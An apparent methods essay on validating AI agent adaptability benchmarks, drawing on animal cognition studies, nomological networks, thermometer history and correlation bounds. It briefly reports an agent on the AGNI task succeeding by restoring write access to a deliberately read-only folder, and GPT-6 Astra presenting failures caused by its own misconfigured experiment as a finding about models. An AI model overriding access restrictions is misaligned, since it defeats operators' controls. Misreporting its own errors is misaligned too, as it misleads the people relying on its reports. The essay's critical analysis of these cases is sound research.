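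Across repeated reversals by nine birds, repeatability was 0.13, with a 95% interval from almost zero to 0.43. Across the tubes and the two boxes, using 15 birds, it was 0.36, with an interval of 0.10 to 0.64. This is surprising because results should normally be more consistent within one test than across different tests. McCune and colleagues suggest that choices between tubes may depend more on side preferences and conflicting memories, because the tubes hide the food while the boxes leave it visible. Training may also have contributed, since it continued until the birds reached a common standard, which reduced the differences between them. The intervals also overlap so much that the difference in repeatability may be due to chance.

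The 0.36 supports convergent validity, but the researchers point out that discriminant validity remains untested. In earlier work, the grackles that reversed quickly were also better at holding back from an unrewarded picture, so all these tests might measure self-control. They might instead measure general learning speed. *A single factor explanation for associative learning performance on colour discrimination problems* describes pheasant chicks that learned two colour preferences and then reversed both. A single factor could explain their performance on all four tasks, which suggests that some chicks learned faster in general.

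### Nine tasks for children and chimpanzees

*The structure of executive functions in preschool children and chimpanzees* (Völter, Reindl and colleagues, 2022) reports the kind of crossed study that agent research lacks. The study measured three abilities, with three tasks each, in 185 children and 55 chimpanzees. Attention shifting was the ability closest to adaptability. In one shifting task, the correct cup depended on which of two shelves the participant was choosing from. The other abilities were working memory and inhibition, such as ignoring a visible reward that was out of reach.

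Before correlating the results, the researchers checked that the tasks caused the kinds of error they were meant to cause. In the shelf task, 76% of the children's errors and 69% of the chimpanzees' were failures to shift. One memory task failed its check with chimpanzees, who did about as well with a distracting second task (65%) as without it (63%). The same check would be useful for Gaia2's Adaptability score, since agents can fail its tasks before the change occurs.

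Correlations between tasks were low to moderate, and they were not especially high between tasks for the same ability. The three tasks for each ability did not form a common factor in either species. A single factor for all the abilities explained 16% of the variance in eight of the children's tasks and 19% in six of the chimpanzees'. It was unclear from the data whether one, two or three factors fitted best.

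Völter and colleagues offer several explanations. The three abilities may not exist as separate capacities at this age or in this species, or researchers may have divided them wrongly. Each task may also have had too many demands specific to it. In one, some children lifted the cups from left to right. Some tasks were only moderately reliable, and only 95 children had valid results on all nine.

The clearer results from human adults, in whom researchers regularly find separate factors for shifting and memory, are also open to question. Tests for adults often resemble each other closely and make similar demands on reading and arithmetic, so some of the apparent structure could be method variance. By the same reasoning, a clear adaptability factor from three terminal tests of AI agents would be less convincing than a weaker one from a terminal test, a phone test and a grid game.

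### The pheasants that survived

Stokes and colleagues had no data on outcomes in real jobs, and recommended checking their results in work such as emergency response. Biologists can sometimes track what happens to their subjects after testing. Madden, Langley and colleagues (2018), in *The quick are the dead*, tested 154 pheasant chicks on reversal learning, released them on a farm at ten weeks old and recorded which were alive 60 days later.

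Seventy-six birds survived and 78 died or disappeared. The survivors had been about 30% slower at reversal learning than the others. The test therefore predicted survival, but in the opposite direction from its usual interpretation.

Madden and colleagues think inflexibility may have been useful on this farm. Feeders supplied grain in fixed places, so a bird that found one and kept returning to it had little reason to wander among predators. Birds that reversed quickly had also explored more as chicks, although exploration did not predict survival. Where food supplies shifted, the more flexible birds might have survived better.

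The effect had the same direction in both years, but it was statistically significant on its own only in the first, when the researchers counted a bird as dead once it stopped appearing on cameras. Their measure of reversal speed, the share of correct choices in a bird's last 15 attempts minus the share in its first 15, was also noisy. For one bird, chance gives that difference a standard error of up to 18 percentage points, compared with an average improvement of 18 points in one year and 25 in the other. Such noise usually hides a relation, though, and would not be expected to create a negative one.

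For AI agents, a comparable result would be a model that quickly abandons failing plans in tests but also abandons sound plans at work. Two adaptability tests could both rank this model as the most adaptable, yet it could still be the wrong choice for a job where conditions rarely change.

### What differs when the test-takers are models

Agents are much easier to retest than animals. With a repeatability of 0.13 for a single reversal, the average of eight reversals has a reliability of

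(8 × 0.13) / (1 + 7 × 0.13) ≈ 0.54

Reaching 0.90 would take about 60 reversals. One grackle in the pilot study took two and a half months to complete 38, and it learned from each one, so the later reversals were not quite the same test. With an AI agent, researchers can run 60 fresh copies at once, with no memory shared between them.

Running each model more times doesn't make related models independent. Völter and colleagues faced a similar problem because their chimpanzees came from two sanctuaries, one of which did better on three tasks and worse on another. They subtracted each sanctuary's average from its chimpanzees' scores before correlating the tasks. Analysts could do the same with each developer's average, but few developers have enough models, and the subtraction would also remove any real advantage that one developer's models have in adapting.

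The typical size of correlations also differs. The chimpanzees' tasks had little in common, so even a moderate correlation between two of them would have been informative. Among AI models, general ability raises most correlations, so a correlation of 0.47 between two tests would be unusually low, and even one of 0.80 would be weak evidence about adaptability.

Tests of agents also use fewer kinds of methods than studies of teams. All the agent tests described so far score what the agent does in a simulated task, and none has people who have worked with the agent rate how well it copes with change. Such ratings would be a more independent check on the scores than another set of simulated tasks.

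The grackle experiment may be the most useful design to copy. Its two groups contained different birds, so some of the difference between them could be due to chance in how the birds were assigned. Researchers can avoid this by training copies of one model, as Singh and colleagues did, and can repeat each kind of training several times to allow for random variation between runs. They could also, for example, train agents on tool failures and test them on hidden rules, and then do the reverse. Logan and colleagues trained birds only on the tubes, so their results cannot show whether practice with puzzle boxes would have made the birds quicker to reverse.

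## A network of predictions for agent adaptability

Training agents on tool failures might not make them better at discovering hidden rules. That result would count against the claim that tests of both abilities measure adaptability only if the claim implied that the training would transfer. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, gave psychologists a way to write down such implications in advance. Their nomological network is a set of stated relations, or laws, that connect a construct to other constructs and to observable things. At least some of these relations must lead to predictions that could be false.

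On this view, a construct gets its meaning from its network. Defining anxiety means stating what makes people anxious, what anxious people do and what else tends to go with anxiety. A new construct has few known relations, so its meaning is vague. Researchers make it more definite by adding relations and testing them.

### What a network adds to correlations

Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear they have failed a psychology exam. Anyone who only wants to predict sweating can use that correlation as it stands. But a researcher who says the test measures proneness to anxiety has to rule out other explanations. The test might measure academic ambition, for example, since ambitious students could also sweat at the news.

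The two explanations lead to different predictions about other observations. In the imagined follow-up studies, the scores correlate at 0.45 with friends' ratings of how tense a student is and at 0.68 with an established anxiety scale. The scores are almost unrelated to social class or career aims, which makes academic ambition an unlikely explanation.

Unlike Campbell and Fiske's criteria, a network can also include experiments and differences between groups, and it can specify that a correlation should be negative, near zero or moderate. For example, Cronbach and Meehl would expect an intelligence test item to correlate with age among schoolchildren but would be suspicious of a correlation of 0.95.

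A strong network can also connect tests that nobody has compared directly. Physicists measure the temperature of the sun and of a gas in a laboratory in entirely different ways, but they call both temperature because one well-supported theory covers both. Such a connection would be useful for the four agent tests from 2026, which have almost no models in common, but no theory of adaptability has enough support yet to provide it.

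### Freiesleben's case for networks

Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, argues that researchers need networks before they can attribute abilities such as reasoning to language models. People who hear that a model reasons well expect more than a high score. They expect it to cope with a complicated legal case, for example, and to have a good memory. Freiesleben wants benchmark designers to state such expectations before writing any questions, so that they do not leave out important parts of the ability. The procedure has four steps:

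1. State which tasks make up the ability and how it relates to other abilities.
2. Build a benchmark for each task, and check that independent benchmarks for the same task agree.
3. Combine the task scores into a weighted average, and check whether it correlates with other abilities as expected.
4. If the results conflict with the expectations, revise the benchmarks or the network.

A weighted average would be a poor measure of adaptability, because an agent usually has to notice a change before it can find the cause, and find the cause before it can make a new plan. Suppose agent A notices 90% of changes, finds the cause of 90% of those, and makes a working plan for only 10% of the causes it finds. Its average is 63%, but it overcomes only 8% of changes. Agent B succeeds 60% of the time at each step, so its average is lower, but it overcomes 22% of changes. A network for adaptability therefore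 needs a rule for how the parts combine.

### The causal objection

In *The concept of validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argue that a test is valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. This is a stricter condition than a matching pattern of relations.

The best argument for this account is that even a perfect correlation between two tests does not show what either one measures. In a thunderstorm, the loudness of the thunder and the brightness of the lightning may rise and fall together because both depend on the strength and distance of the discharge, but a microphone recording the thunder does not measure light. Similarly, two adaptability tests could agree perfectly because newer models do better on both, even if neither measures adaptability.

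A network may also fit several attributes at once. An agent that habitually checks its work will notice more changes and find more causes, so carefulness would fit many of the relations a researcher might propose for adaptability. Freiesleben quotes Borsboom's objection that few psychological terms, if any, can be identified unambiguously by their relations.

Freiesleben replies that it is unclear what it would mean for a model to have reasoning as an internal attribute, beyond behaving in ways that people associate with reasoning. Studies of models' internal workings have mostly found mechanisms for narrow things, such as addition or facts about particular places. If researchers refused to speak of abilities until they found more, they would give up words that help people predict what models do. Freiesleben adds that researchers can build richer networks for models than for people, because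 running another benchmark on a model is easier than bringing people back for another test.

More benchmarks add relations to the network, but the small number of independent models still leaves each correlation uncertain. Freiesleben argues that if real causes exist, they will produce systematic correlations, so a network that matches the data passes at least a necessary test. Causes usually do produce such correlations, but opposite effects can cancel out. If repeating a failed action helps with temporary faults and wastes time with permanent ones, a test that mixes the two may show no correlation between persistence and success, even though persistence affects success with each kind of fault.

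Researchers can test some of the causal claims without settling whether a model has an inner attribute called adaptability. Freiesleben points out that one behaviour does not generally cause another, since a model's answers on one benchmark have no effect on its answers on a different one. But within a single run, an agent's earlier behaviour affects its later behaviour. An agent that opens an error log can use the contents to choose its next command. Researchers can change the log's contents and see whether the agent's plan changes.

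### Score meaning and score use

Messick argues in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* that validity is a property of how people interpret a score and the actions they base on it, rather than of the test itself. Kane later refined this account, in which researchers check whether the evidence supports each inference from a score.

The account's main strength is explaining how one score can justify some conclusions and not others. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Its success is reasonable evidence that it can answer textbook questions on linear algebra, but much weaker evidence that it reasons about mathematics like a human expert. Similarly, a ToolMaze score is better evidence of how well a booking agent copes when its tools sometimes fail than of how adaptable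 it is in general.

Messick also includes the consequences of using a test, including unintended ones, in the construct's network, so the theory and the interpretation of scores have to take them into account. On the AGNI task with the read-only folder, for example, an agent can succeed by restoring write access. If a company's administrators had locked the folder on purpose, the same behaviour would be a security breach. A company that chose its agents by their AGNI scores might select agents that override its restrictions.

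Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, objects that this account combines two questions that need different evidence. In the example, even if researchers showed that AGNI measures adaptability correctly, the company could still be wrong to use it for choosing agents. Shepard (2016), in *Evaluating test validity*, defends the combination. The professional standards for testing define validity by how well evidence and theory support an interpretation of scores for a proposed use, and Shepard regards this as progress after a century of disagreement. Cizek's distinction is more helpful for the locked folder, because it lets the company see that the fault is in how it uses the score, which a better adaptability test would not fix.

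Freiesleben mainly objects that the account focuses on what people infer from scores and offers little help in working out what the test measures. Kane partly agrees, since he says inferences about theoretical constructs typically need a network. The two approaches are therefore compatible: a research group could use a network to test whether a score reflects adaptability, and a company would still need its own evidence before using that score to decide which agents can work unsupervised.

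### A small network for adaptability

The network below is an illustration, not an established theory. It includes three abilities that the agent tests already combine: noticing a change, finding its cause (diagnosis) and revising the plan. It adds three more parts:

- **Exploration:** acting to gain information.
- **Persistence:** repeating the same approach after a failure.
- **Ordinary competence:** succeeding when nothing has changed.

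In this network, noticing makes diagnosis possible, and diagnosis makes plan revision possible. Exploration helps with noticing and diagnosis, and ordinary competence helps at every step. Persistence helps if the failure is temporary and hinders if it is permanent. For a permanent change, the chance of success is

P(success) = n × d × r × c

Here *n* is the chance that the agent notices the change, and *d* is the chance that it finds the cause once it has noticed. *r* is the chance that it makes a working plan once it knows the cause, and *c* is the chance that it then completes the rest of the task. With the invented values *n* = 0.80, *d* = 0.70, *r* = 0.90 and *c* = 0.95, the agent succeeds 48% of the time. If researchers tell it exactly what has changed, *n* and *d* both become 1 and success rises to 86%.

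The table lists eight predictions from this network. A plus sign means the two things should rise together, and a minus sign means one should fall as the other rises. The last column covers the agent studies described in earlier sections.

| Prediction | Result that would count against it | Tested? |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosing a change reduces the loss it causes (−) | Agents do no better when told | Yes: disclosure recovered about 72% of AGNI's average gap on one task set |
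| Supplying a working fix as well reduces the loss further (−) | The fix adds nothing to disclosure | Not separately: ToolMaze's warning combined both kinds of help |
| Noticing goes with success (+), more strongly for silent changes than for disclosed ones | The relation is equally strong for both | No |
| Limiting exploration reduces success (−), more after a hidden change than in a stable environment | The limit costs the same in both | Only indirectly: GPT-6 Sol explored more when AdaExploreBench's rule changed |
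| When steps are limited, persistence raises success after temporary failures (+) and lowers it after permanent ones (−) | Persistence has the same effect in both cases | No, although ToolMaze includes both kinds of failure |
| Ordinary competence raises success after a change (+), but equally competent models still differ | Equally competent models always lose the same amount | Partly: two such models differed in AGNI, but task selection may have exaggerated this |
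| Training on changes raises success in new settings more than ordinary training does (+) | Ordinary training helps as much | Partly: it did so in AGNI, but one model designed the changes for both training and testing |
| Models that revise failing plans well do not abandon sound plans more often (0 or −) | They do abandon sound plans more often | No |

Telling an agent about an obstacle will nearly always help, so the success of the first prediction only weakly supports the network. The prediction about training is riskier, because it would probably fail if success after a change reflected only ordinary competence on harder tasks.

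The last prediction has a similar purpose to the checks on academic ambition in Cronbach and Meehl's example. A model that constantly switches plans would recover quickly from many changes, so it would look adaptable. Researchers could rule this out by counting how often a model drops a plan that was working.

### Why an intervention says more than a correlation

If models that notice more changes also overcome more of them, noticing may be the reason, or newer models may be better at both. An experiment on copies of one model can separate these explanations, because the copies have the same training and harness. If researchers give half of the copies extra information and those copies succeed more often, the cause is the information or how the researchers presented it.

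Cronbach and Meehl likewise considered it more powerful to retest people after an experimental intervention than after events no one had controlled. They describe patients who did worse on a maze test after brain surgery but no worse on ordinary verbal tests. The psychologist Porteus argued from this that the maze test was the better measure of planning. Researchers could similarly test an agent by hiding its error messages. The agent should get worse at noticing but succeed just as often on unchanged tasks that produce no errors.

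An intervention can also expose a poor measure. Cronbach and Meehl cite the argument that a mental test responds to a real improvement if coaching raises both test scores and schoolwork, but is a poor measure of intellectual functioning if coaching raises only the test scores. The same kind of failure occurred in the AGNI experiments, where a reward for labelling commands as diagnosis or revision produced many more labels but less success.

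Researchers may change more about a prompt than they intend. A sentence that discloses a change also makes the prompt longer and hints that the task is difficult. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, cites a study in which relabelling two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of a model's moral preferences. Lin concludes that research treating language models as psychological subjects needs experimental controls as well as evidence of what the scores mean. A suitable control for disclosure would be a true but irrelevant sentence of the same length about the computer. If the irrelevant sentence helped as much as the disclosure, knowing about the change would not explain the improvement.

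An experiment on one model also doesn't explain why different models get different scores. Practice on changed tasks improved Qwen3-8B, but GPT-5.5 may outperform Grok-4.20 for some other reason. Explaining that difference requires comparing models, so correlations across models are still useful.

### When a prediction fails

Cronbach and Meehl give three possible explanations for a failed prediction: the test does not measure the construct, the theory is wrong, or the experiment was a poor check of the prediction. A prediction depends on several assumptions, so its failure does not show which of them is false. Philosophers call this the Duhem–Quine problem.

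According to AGNI's labels for Endless Terminals, in runs on changed tasks GPT-5.5 found the cause 78.5% of the time and succeeded 74.5% of the time. If every success came after it had found the cause, it succeeded in 74.5 / 78.5, or about 95%, of the runs where it found the cause. The formula above therefore predicts about 95% success with disclosure. But no model recovered more than 82.1% of its gap, so GPT-5.5 reached at most 93%.

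The difference of two points may be chance. If it is real, there are at least three possible explanations:

- The labels may be wrong about when GPT-5.5 found the cause, which would be a fault in the test.
- An agent may learn more from investigating a fault than from reading a description of it, in which case the theory needs changing.
- The changes that GPT-5.5 diagnosed may have been easier to fix than the rest. The calculation would then fail because of a helper assumption, that all changes are equally easy to fix once an agent knows the cause.

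Researchers could check the last explanation by comparing success with and without disclosure separately for each change.

Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmark first, because methods for validating AI benchmarks are still immature. This is sensible when a test has obvious faults, such as very few attempts or most models scoring near zero, but doing it routinely would prevent the theory from ever being shown wrong. Cronbach and Meehl base the choice between blaming the test and blaming the theory on how much earlier evidence supports each, and they require new data after a change to either. For adaptability, neither has much support yet. Researchers could limit later excuses by stating in advance which faults would disqualify a test.

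Someone who only wants to use a test does not have to find out which part failed. Cronbach and Meehl put the burden of proof on the test and say that nobody should base final decisions on it until its predictions agree with the data.

### Networks loose enough to fit anything

If a network predicts only that persistence is "related to" adaptability, any result will fit it. A researcher can praise persistent agents' determination when they do well and blame their inflexibility when they do badly. The prediction in the table avoids this by specifying when persistence should help and when it should hinder.

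When the tests are of AI models, predicting only the direction of a correlation is also too easy, because general ability makes most of the models' scores rise together. A prediction of the correlation's size is easier to prove wrong. Cronbach and Meehl show how to use the size of a correlation to set limits on what a test could be measuring. If researchers define creativity as independent of arithmetic knowledge, and a creativity test correlates at 0.40 with an arithmetic test, at least 16% (0.40²) of the reliable variance in the creativity scores has nothing to do with creativity.

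The same reasoning applies to AGNI. Base success explains 84% of the variance in novel success on Endless Terminals, so if adaptability is by definition independent of ordinary competence, it can explain at most about 16% of the variance. This limit doesn't apply if competence consists partly of adaptability. Researchers therefore need to choose a definition of adaptability before they can use this figure to judge the test.

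Research groups may define adaptability differently. In Cronbach and Meehl's example, one researcher uses "aggressiveness" to mean open attacks on others, while another includes hidden hostility, so the same evidence can convince the first that a test is invalid and the second that it is valid. ToolMaze counts stopping as a success when a task has no solution, whereas every changed task in AGNI has a solution that the agent must find. A group that revises its network after a failed prediction also changes its definition of adaptability, and should report that change.

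Even psychologists often skip this work. Schimmack complains in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers use networks to quantify validity, which leaves the validity of many popular measures unknown. *Repositioning Construct Validity Theory* instead argues that researchers should stop validating constructs through networks and evaluate whole theories by how well they explain things. A list of signed predictions would not meet that standard. The sequence from noticing to diagnosis to plan revision comes closer because it explains why disclosure should help.

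### Relations borrowed from people

Freiesleben recommends starting with an established theory of human abilities, because readers will understand words such as "reasoning" in their human sense. The suggested theory, Cattell–Horn–Carroll, links reasoning closely to working memory. Freiesleben accepts that the theory may need changes for language models, and cites studies suggesting that a model can score extremely high on reasoning and very low on working memory.

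Lin is more sceptical about borrowing from human psychology, and notes that a model may agree with both "I am an extrovert" and "I am an introvert". A questionnaire that works for people may therefore not work for models. Lin recommends developing computational analogs, which keep a construct's role in a theory but redefine the construct to fit how models work.

Persistence would need such a redefinition. Repeated attempts by a person usually suggest determination, because each attempt takes effort and failure is discouraging. An agent may repeat a command only because it has no record of the previous attempt, or stop because it is near its turn limit. A computational analog could be the chance that an agent repeats a failed action when it has plenty of turns left and the earlier failure is still in its context.

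Relations between the parts may also depend on the harness. ARC-AGI-3's original harness, for example, discarded the model's reasoning after every action. In such a harness, noticing a change might hardly affect later plans unless the agent wrote it down. Researchers could test this by running the same model in harnesses that keep and discard its reasoning, and comparing how often noticing a change leads to a new plan.

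## What agreement among tests says about real outcomes

Even if every prediction in a network for adaptability came true in simulated tasks, researchers would still not know whether the scores predict what agents do at work. Evidence that scores predict real outcomes, called outcome validity, is scarce for agents. Thermometers are the best precedent for relying on agreement among tests without such evidence. Scientists improved them by comparing them with one another before anyone had an independent standard of temperature.

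### Thermometers without a standard

In 1693 the astronomer Edmond Halley complained that each workman marked thermometers by a private standard, "without any agreement or reference to one another". *Inventing Temperature*, NYU lecture notes on the philosopher Hasok Chang's book of the same name, includes this complaint and describes how makers looked for fixed points, which are events that always happen at the same temperature. They could mark a thermometer at the melting point of ice and the boiling point of water, then divide the distance between the marks into 100 equal steps.

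Thermometers filled with different liquids then agreed at both ends of the scale but not in between. The NYU notes give these readings, in degrees Celsius, for three thermometers at the same five temperatures:

| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

Nobody could tell which thermometer was right. To find out which liquid expands evenly, a maker needed another way to measure temperature, and that method would have needed checking in the same way. Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement.

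The correlation alone would not have shown that the mercury and water thermometers disagree. Their readings in the table correlate at 0.96 and put the five temperatures in the same order, but the water thermometer shows 26 when the mercury one shows 50.

In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault required thermometers of one type to give the same reading however they were built. Mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass diverged by more than 5°C at high temperatures, while air thermometers filled to different densities stayed within about 0.3°C of each other. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* explains that the air thermometer was more consistent than its rivals, but that this did not prove it correct. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, then used Regnault's observations to calculate an absolute scale from the theory of heat engines,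 so comparing thermometers had helped to produce the independent standard they lacked.

Regnault had advantages over researchers who compare agent tests. He could expose two thermometers to the same temperature, so any difference in their readings came from the instruments. The four adaptability tests from 2026 have almost no models in common, and a model's score also depends on its harness and settings. Regnault also deliberately varied the likely causes of error, such as the type of glass. Researchers could similarly run one adaptability test with several harnesses, simulated users and graders, but they rarely do.

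Thermometer makers also knew in advance that boiling water is hotter than ice, so nobody would have accepted a thermometer that showed the opposite. For agents, a fixed point would be a system whose adaptability is known from how it was built. A script that replays a recorded solution cannot adapt, so it should score close to zero on any test of adaptability. AGNI includes this kind of check by requiring the old reference solution to fail on every changed task. ARC-AGI-3's public games fail the check, since a program that replays human moves scores 100% on them. There is no equally clear fixed point for the top of the scale.

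#### Beyond the range of the comparison

Kilns were too hot for ordinary thermometers, so the potter Josiah Wedgwood measured their heat by how much pieces of clay shrank. His critics used other methods, such as timing how long a hot object took to cool. Chang judges that each of the critics' standards was as poorly established as Wedgwood's, and that their "main strength was in their agreement with each other" (quoted in the NYU notes). This agreement was some evidence for their accuracy because the methods relied on different physical processes, which were unlikely to go wrong in the same way.

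However, Regnault's own comparisons reached only about 340°C, so they didn't directly support using air thermometers in a much hotter kiln. Agreement on short simulated tasks is similarly weak evidence about a job that lasts a month. One of Chang's conditions for extending a scale, which the NYU notes call "overlap", is that the old and new standards should agree wherever both apply. For agents, the overlap would be jobs with both test scores and records of what happened, but researchers lack these data.

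### How much one test can borrow from another

Suppose that deployment records did exist for one test. Test A's scores correlate with success at work at *x*, and test A correlates with test B at *p*. Test B's correlation with success at work must then lie within

xp ± √((1 − x²)(1 − p²))

If *p* is 0.8 and *x* is 0.5, the range is 0.40 ± 0.52, or −0.12 to 0.92. So test B might predict success much better than test A does, or it might not predict success at all.

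The limits come from treating a correlation as the cosine of the angle between two sets of scores. *Nearly parallel is nearly transitive* (2019) gives the formula that connects three such angles. A correlation of 0.8 is an angle of about 37°, and one of 0.5 is an angle of 60°. The angle between test B and success at work can therefore be anything from 60 − 37 = 23° to 60 + 37 = 97°, so their correlation can be anything from 0.92 down to −0.12.

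The table gives the range for test B at several levels of agreement.

| Agreement between A and B | A predicts outcomes at 0.3 | At 0.5 | At 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −0.68 to 0.98 | −0.50 to 1.00 | −0.27 to 0.97 |
| 0.80 | −0.33 to 0.81 | −0.12 to 0.92 | 0.13 to 0.99 |
| 0.95 | −0.01 to 0.58 | 0.20 to 0.75 | 0.44 to 0.89 |
| 0.99 | 0.16 to 0.43 | 0.37 to 0.62 | 0.59 to 0.79 |

If test A has a positive correlation *x* with the real outcome and a positive correlation *p* with test B, then test B is certain to correlate positively with the outcome only if x² + p² is greater than 1, as R-bloggers' *Correlation is not transitive, in general at least* derives. When *x* is 0.5, the two tests have to correlate at more than about 0.87.

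The low end of the range is realistic. Suppose test B measures only skill with terminal commands, and that this skill accounts for 64% of the variance in test A. The other 36% comes from an unrelated ability to notice silent changes. The two tests would then correlate at 0.80. In a job that requires noticing changes but hardly any terminal commands, test A could correlate with success at 0.50 and test B at zero.

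The middle of the range, 0.40, is a sensible best guess only if the analyst knows nothing else about why the scores are related, as a commenter on the forum post *when is correlation transitive* points out. With agent tests, the analyst usually does know something else, such as whether both tests use the same harness.

In practice *p* is also uncertain. With 20 independent models, an observed correlation of 0.80 has a 95% interval of about 0.55 to 0.92. If *p* is at the lower end of that interval, the range for test B starts at −0.44, even if *x* is known exactly.

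For agents, we usually don't know how well either test predicts real outcomes, and agreement between the tests can't establish this on its own. Two tests can agree perfectly even if neither predicts outcomes. For example, if both rank models mainly by general ability, and every model is already able enough for a certain job, neither test will predict which models do that job well.

Agreement between two tests limits how much they can differ in how well they predict an outcome. If the tests correlate at *p*, their correlations with any outcome can differ by at most √(2(1 − *p*)), which is 0.63 when *p* is 0.8. To guarantee a difference of no more than 0.10, *p* must be at least 0.995. Gaia2's Adaptability and Execution scores correlate at about 0.98, so their correlations with an outcome could still differ by up to 0.21.

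### Two models that tied on benchmarks

Models with similar benchmark scores can perform differently on real work. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI builds by combining many benchmarks. But when Hong tested both models in November 2026 on tasks from Epoch's own work, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2.

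In an earlier round of the evaluation, in October, researchers gave models tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly and graded the output by the criteria they would use for an employee's work (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. The round covered six models and 11 tasks, which ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

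These tasks measure the quality of work, and adaptability is only part of that. In October, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with an output limit that was too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported those failures as a key finding about the models. An adaptable agent would have noticed the problem, found the cause and run the experiment again. Claude Fable 5.1, on a different task, designed a chart with far too much information. Nothing had changed or broken during that task, so the mistake reflects poor judgement about design. An average over both kinds of task does not show which model adapts better.

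The index could also predict work quality well across a wide range of models despite the 17-point gap. Suppose the index correlated with work scores at 0.90, and work scores had a standard deviation of 25 points across models. The difference in work scores between two models with the same index value would then have a standard deviation of about 15 points. The index could reliably separate strong models from weak ones and still give little help in choosing between the two leaders.

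A merged index can also hide differences that cancel out. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports that GPT-6 Astra led the index with 166 to Claude Fable 5.1's 164 and set a record of 170 on the mathematics benchmarks, but trailed on software engineering, 164 to 167.

Tests of realistic work can also disagree with one another. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 professional tasks in fields such as chip design, finance and law, although it did badly at software engineering. The difference from Epoch's result may come from the choice of tasks, the grading or chance. Whatever the reason, performance at work is more than one outcome, and a test may predict some of these outcomes but not others, so a law firm and a research group could need different tests.

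### Rankings that changed on hidden tasks

A ranking can also fail to carry over to new tasks within the same benchmark. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) analyses a competition in which teams built agents for industrial maintenance. Every team had to use the same language model, LLaMA-3-70B, so the competition compared only the software around the model. Teams could change how the agent planned its work in the planning track, and how it carried out a fixed plan in the execution track.

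Teams could see their scores on 11 public scenarios. The organisers then ran each team's best public entry on 11 hidden scenarios about types of equipment that had not appeared before.

| | Planning | Execution |
|---|---|---|
| Entries | 20 | 13 |
| Average public score | 54.0 | 54.5 |
| Average hidden score | 42.7 | 53.2 |
| Rank correlation, public with hidden | 0.69 | −0.13 |

In the execution track, the public leader fell from 72.7% to 45.5%, while two other teams rose from 45.5% to 63.6%. *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, which shares an author with the competition analysis, uses these results as its main evidence that rankings do not transfer.

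The evidence for the execution track is weaker than the figure of −0.13 suggests. The 95% interval for that figure runs from about −0.64 to 0.45. The scores are also coarse, as the leader's drop from 8 scenarios out of 11 to 5 shows. An agent that passes about half of such scenarios has a standard error of 15 percentage points on each set and 21 on the difference between two sets. Choosing each team's best public entry also favours entries that were lucky on the public scenarios. The public ranking may have failed to predict the hidden one largely because it contained little information.

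*Beyond Static Leaderboards* also reports large changes in success when conditions change. In one industrial benchmark, the pass rate was 84.1% for bearings and 42.7% for motors, although the task format was the same. It was 80.6% for precisely worded requests and 48.6% for the vaguer ones that operators tend to make. Another study compared six agent benchmarks and found rank correlations between 0.32 and 0.85. By the formula above, if one test has a predictive value of 0.50 and a second test correlates with it at even 0.85, the second test's predictive value could be anywhere from −0.03 to 0.88.

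#### Ranking agents by how well their results transfer

*Beyond Static Leaderboards* proposes that leaderboards should reward agents whose results hold up under new conditions. It sets out three checks, each harder than the one before:

1. Rank the agents on some of a benchmark's scenarios and see whether the ranking holds on the rest.
2. Rank them on all but one type of equipment and see whether the ranking holds for the type left out.
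3. Reword the requests, rename the equipment, express dates differently or add irrelevant details, and see whether the ranking survives.

An agent's score would then be

α × M − β × S − γ × Q

*M* is the agent's average result on the ordinary scenarios. *S* is the standard deviation of its rank across the checks, and *Q* is the spread of the middle half of its scenario scores. Nobody has yet chosen the weights α, β and γ or tested whether the formula works.

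The proposal includes conditions under which its supporters should abandon it. For example, if the ordinary ranking correlated at 0.85 or more with the new rankings on at least two of the three checks, ordinary leaderboards would be good enough. But the formula has a flaw, because *S* rises when an agent's rank changes in either direction. An agent that rose from tenth place to second under new conditions would lose as many points for instability as one that fell from second to tenth.

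The paper calls this approach ranking by predictive validity, but all three checks compare benchmark results with other benchmark results. They rigorously test whether a ranking generalises, and a leaderboard that failed them would be a poor guide to deployment. Passing them would not establish outcome validity, which requires comparing the leaderboard's rankings with events at real industrial sites.

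### What a study of real outcomes would need

Some evaluations come closer to real outcomes without tracking agents in actual use. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the Center for AI Safety, describes the Remote Labor Index, which gives agents real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human judges compare the results with work by paid professionals, and an agent succeeds if its work is at least as good. But the judges see only the finished product, so an agent that met no obstacles could receive the same grade as one that overcame five. The index therefore could not validate an adaptability test by itself.

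A study of whether agreement among tests predicts real outcomes would have to record obstacles as well as results. Researchers could assign incoming jobs to models at random, log every case in which a tool failed or a requirement changed, and count how often each model finished without human help. Random assignment matters because companies may otherwise give their hardest jobs to the models they trust most, which would make those models look worse than they are.

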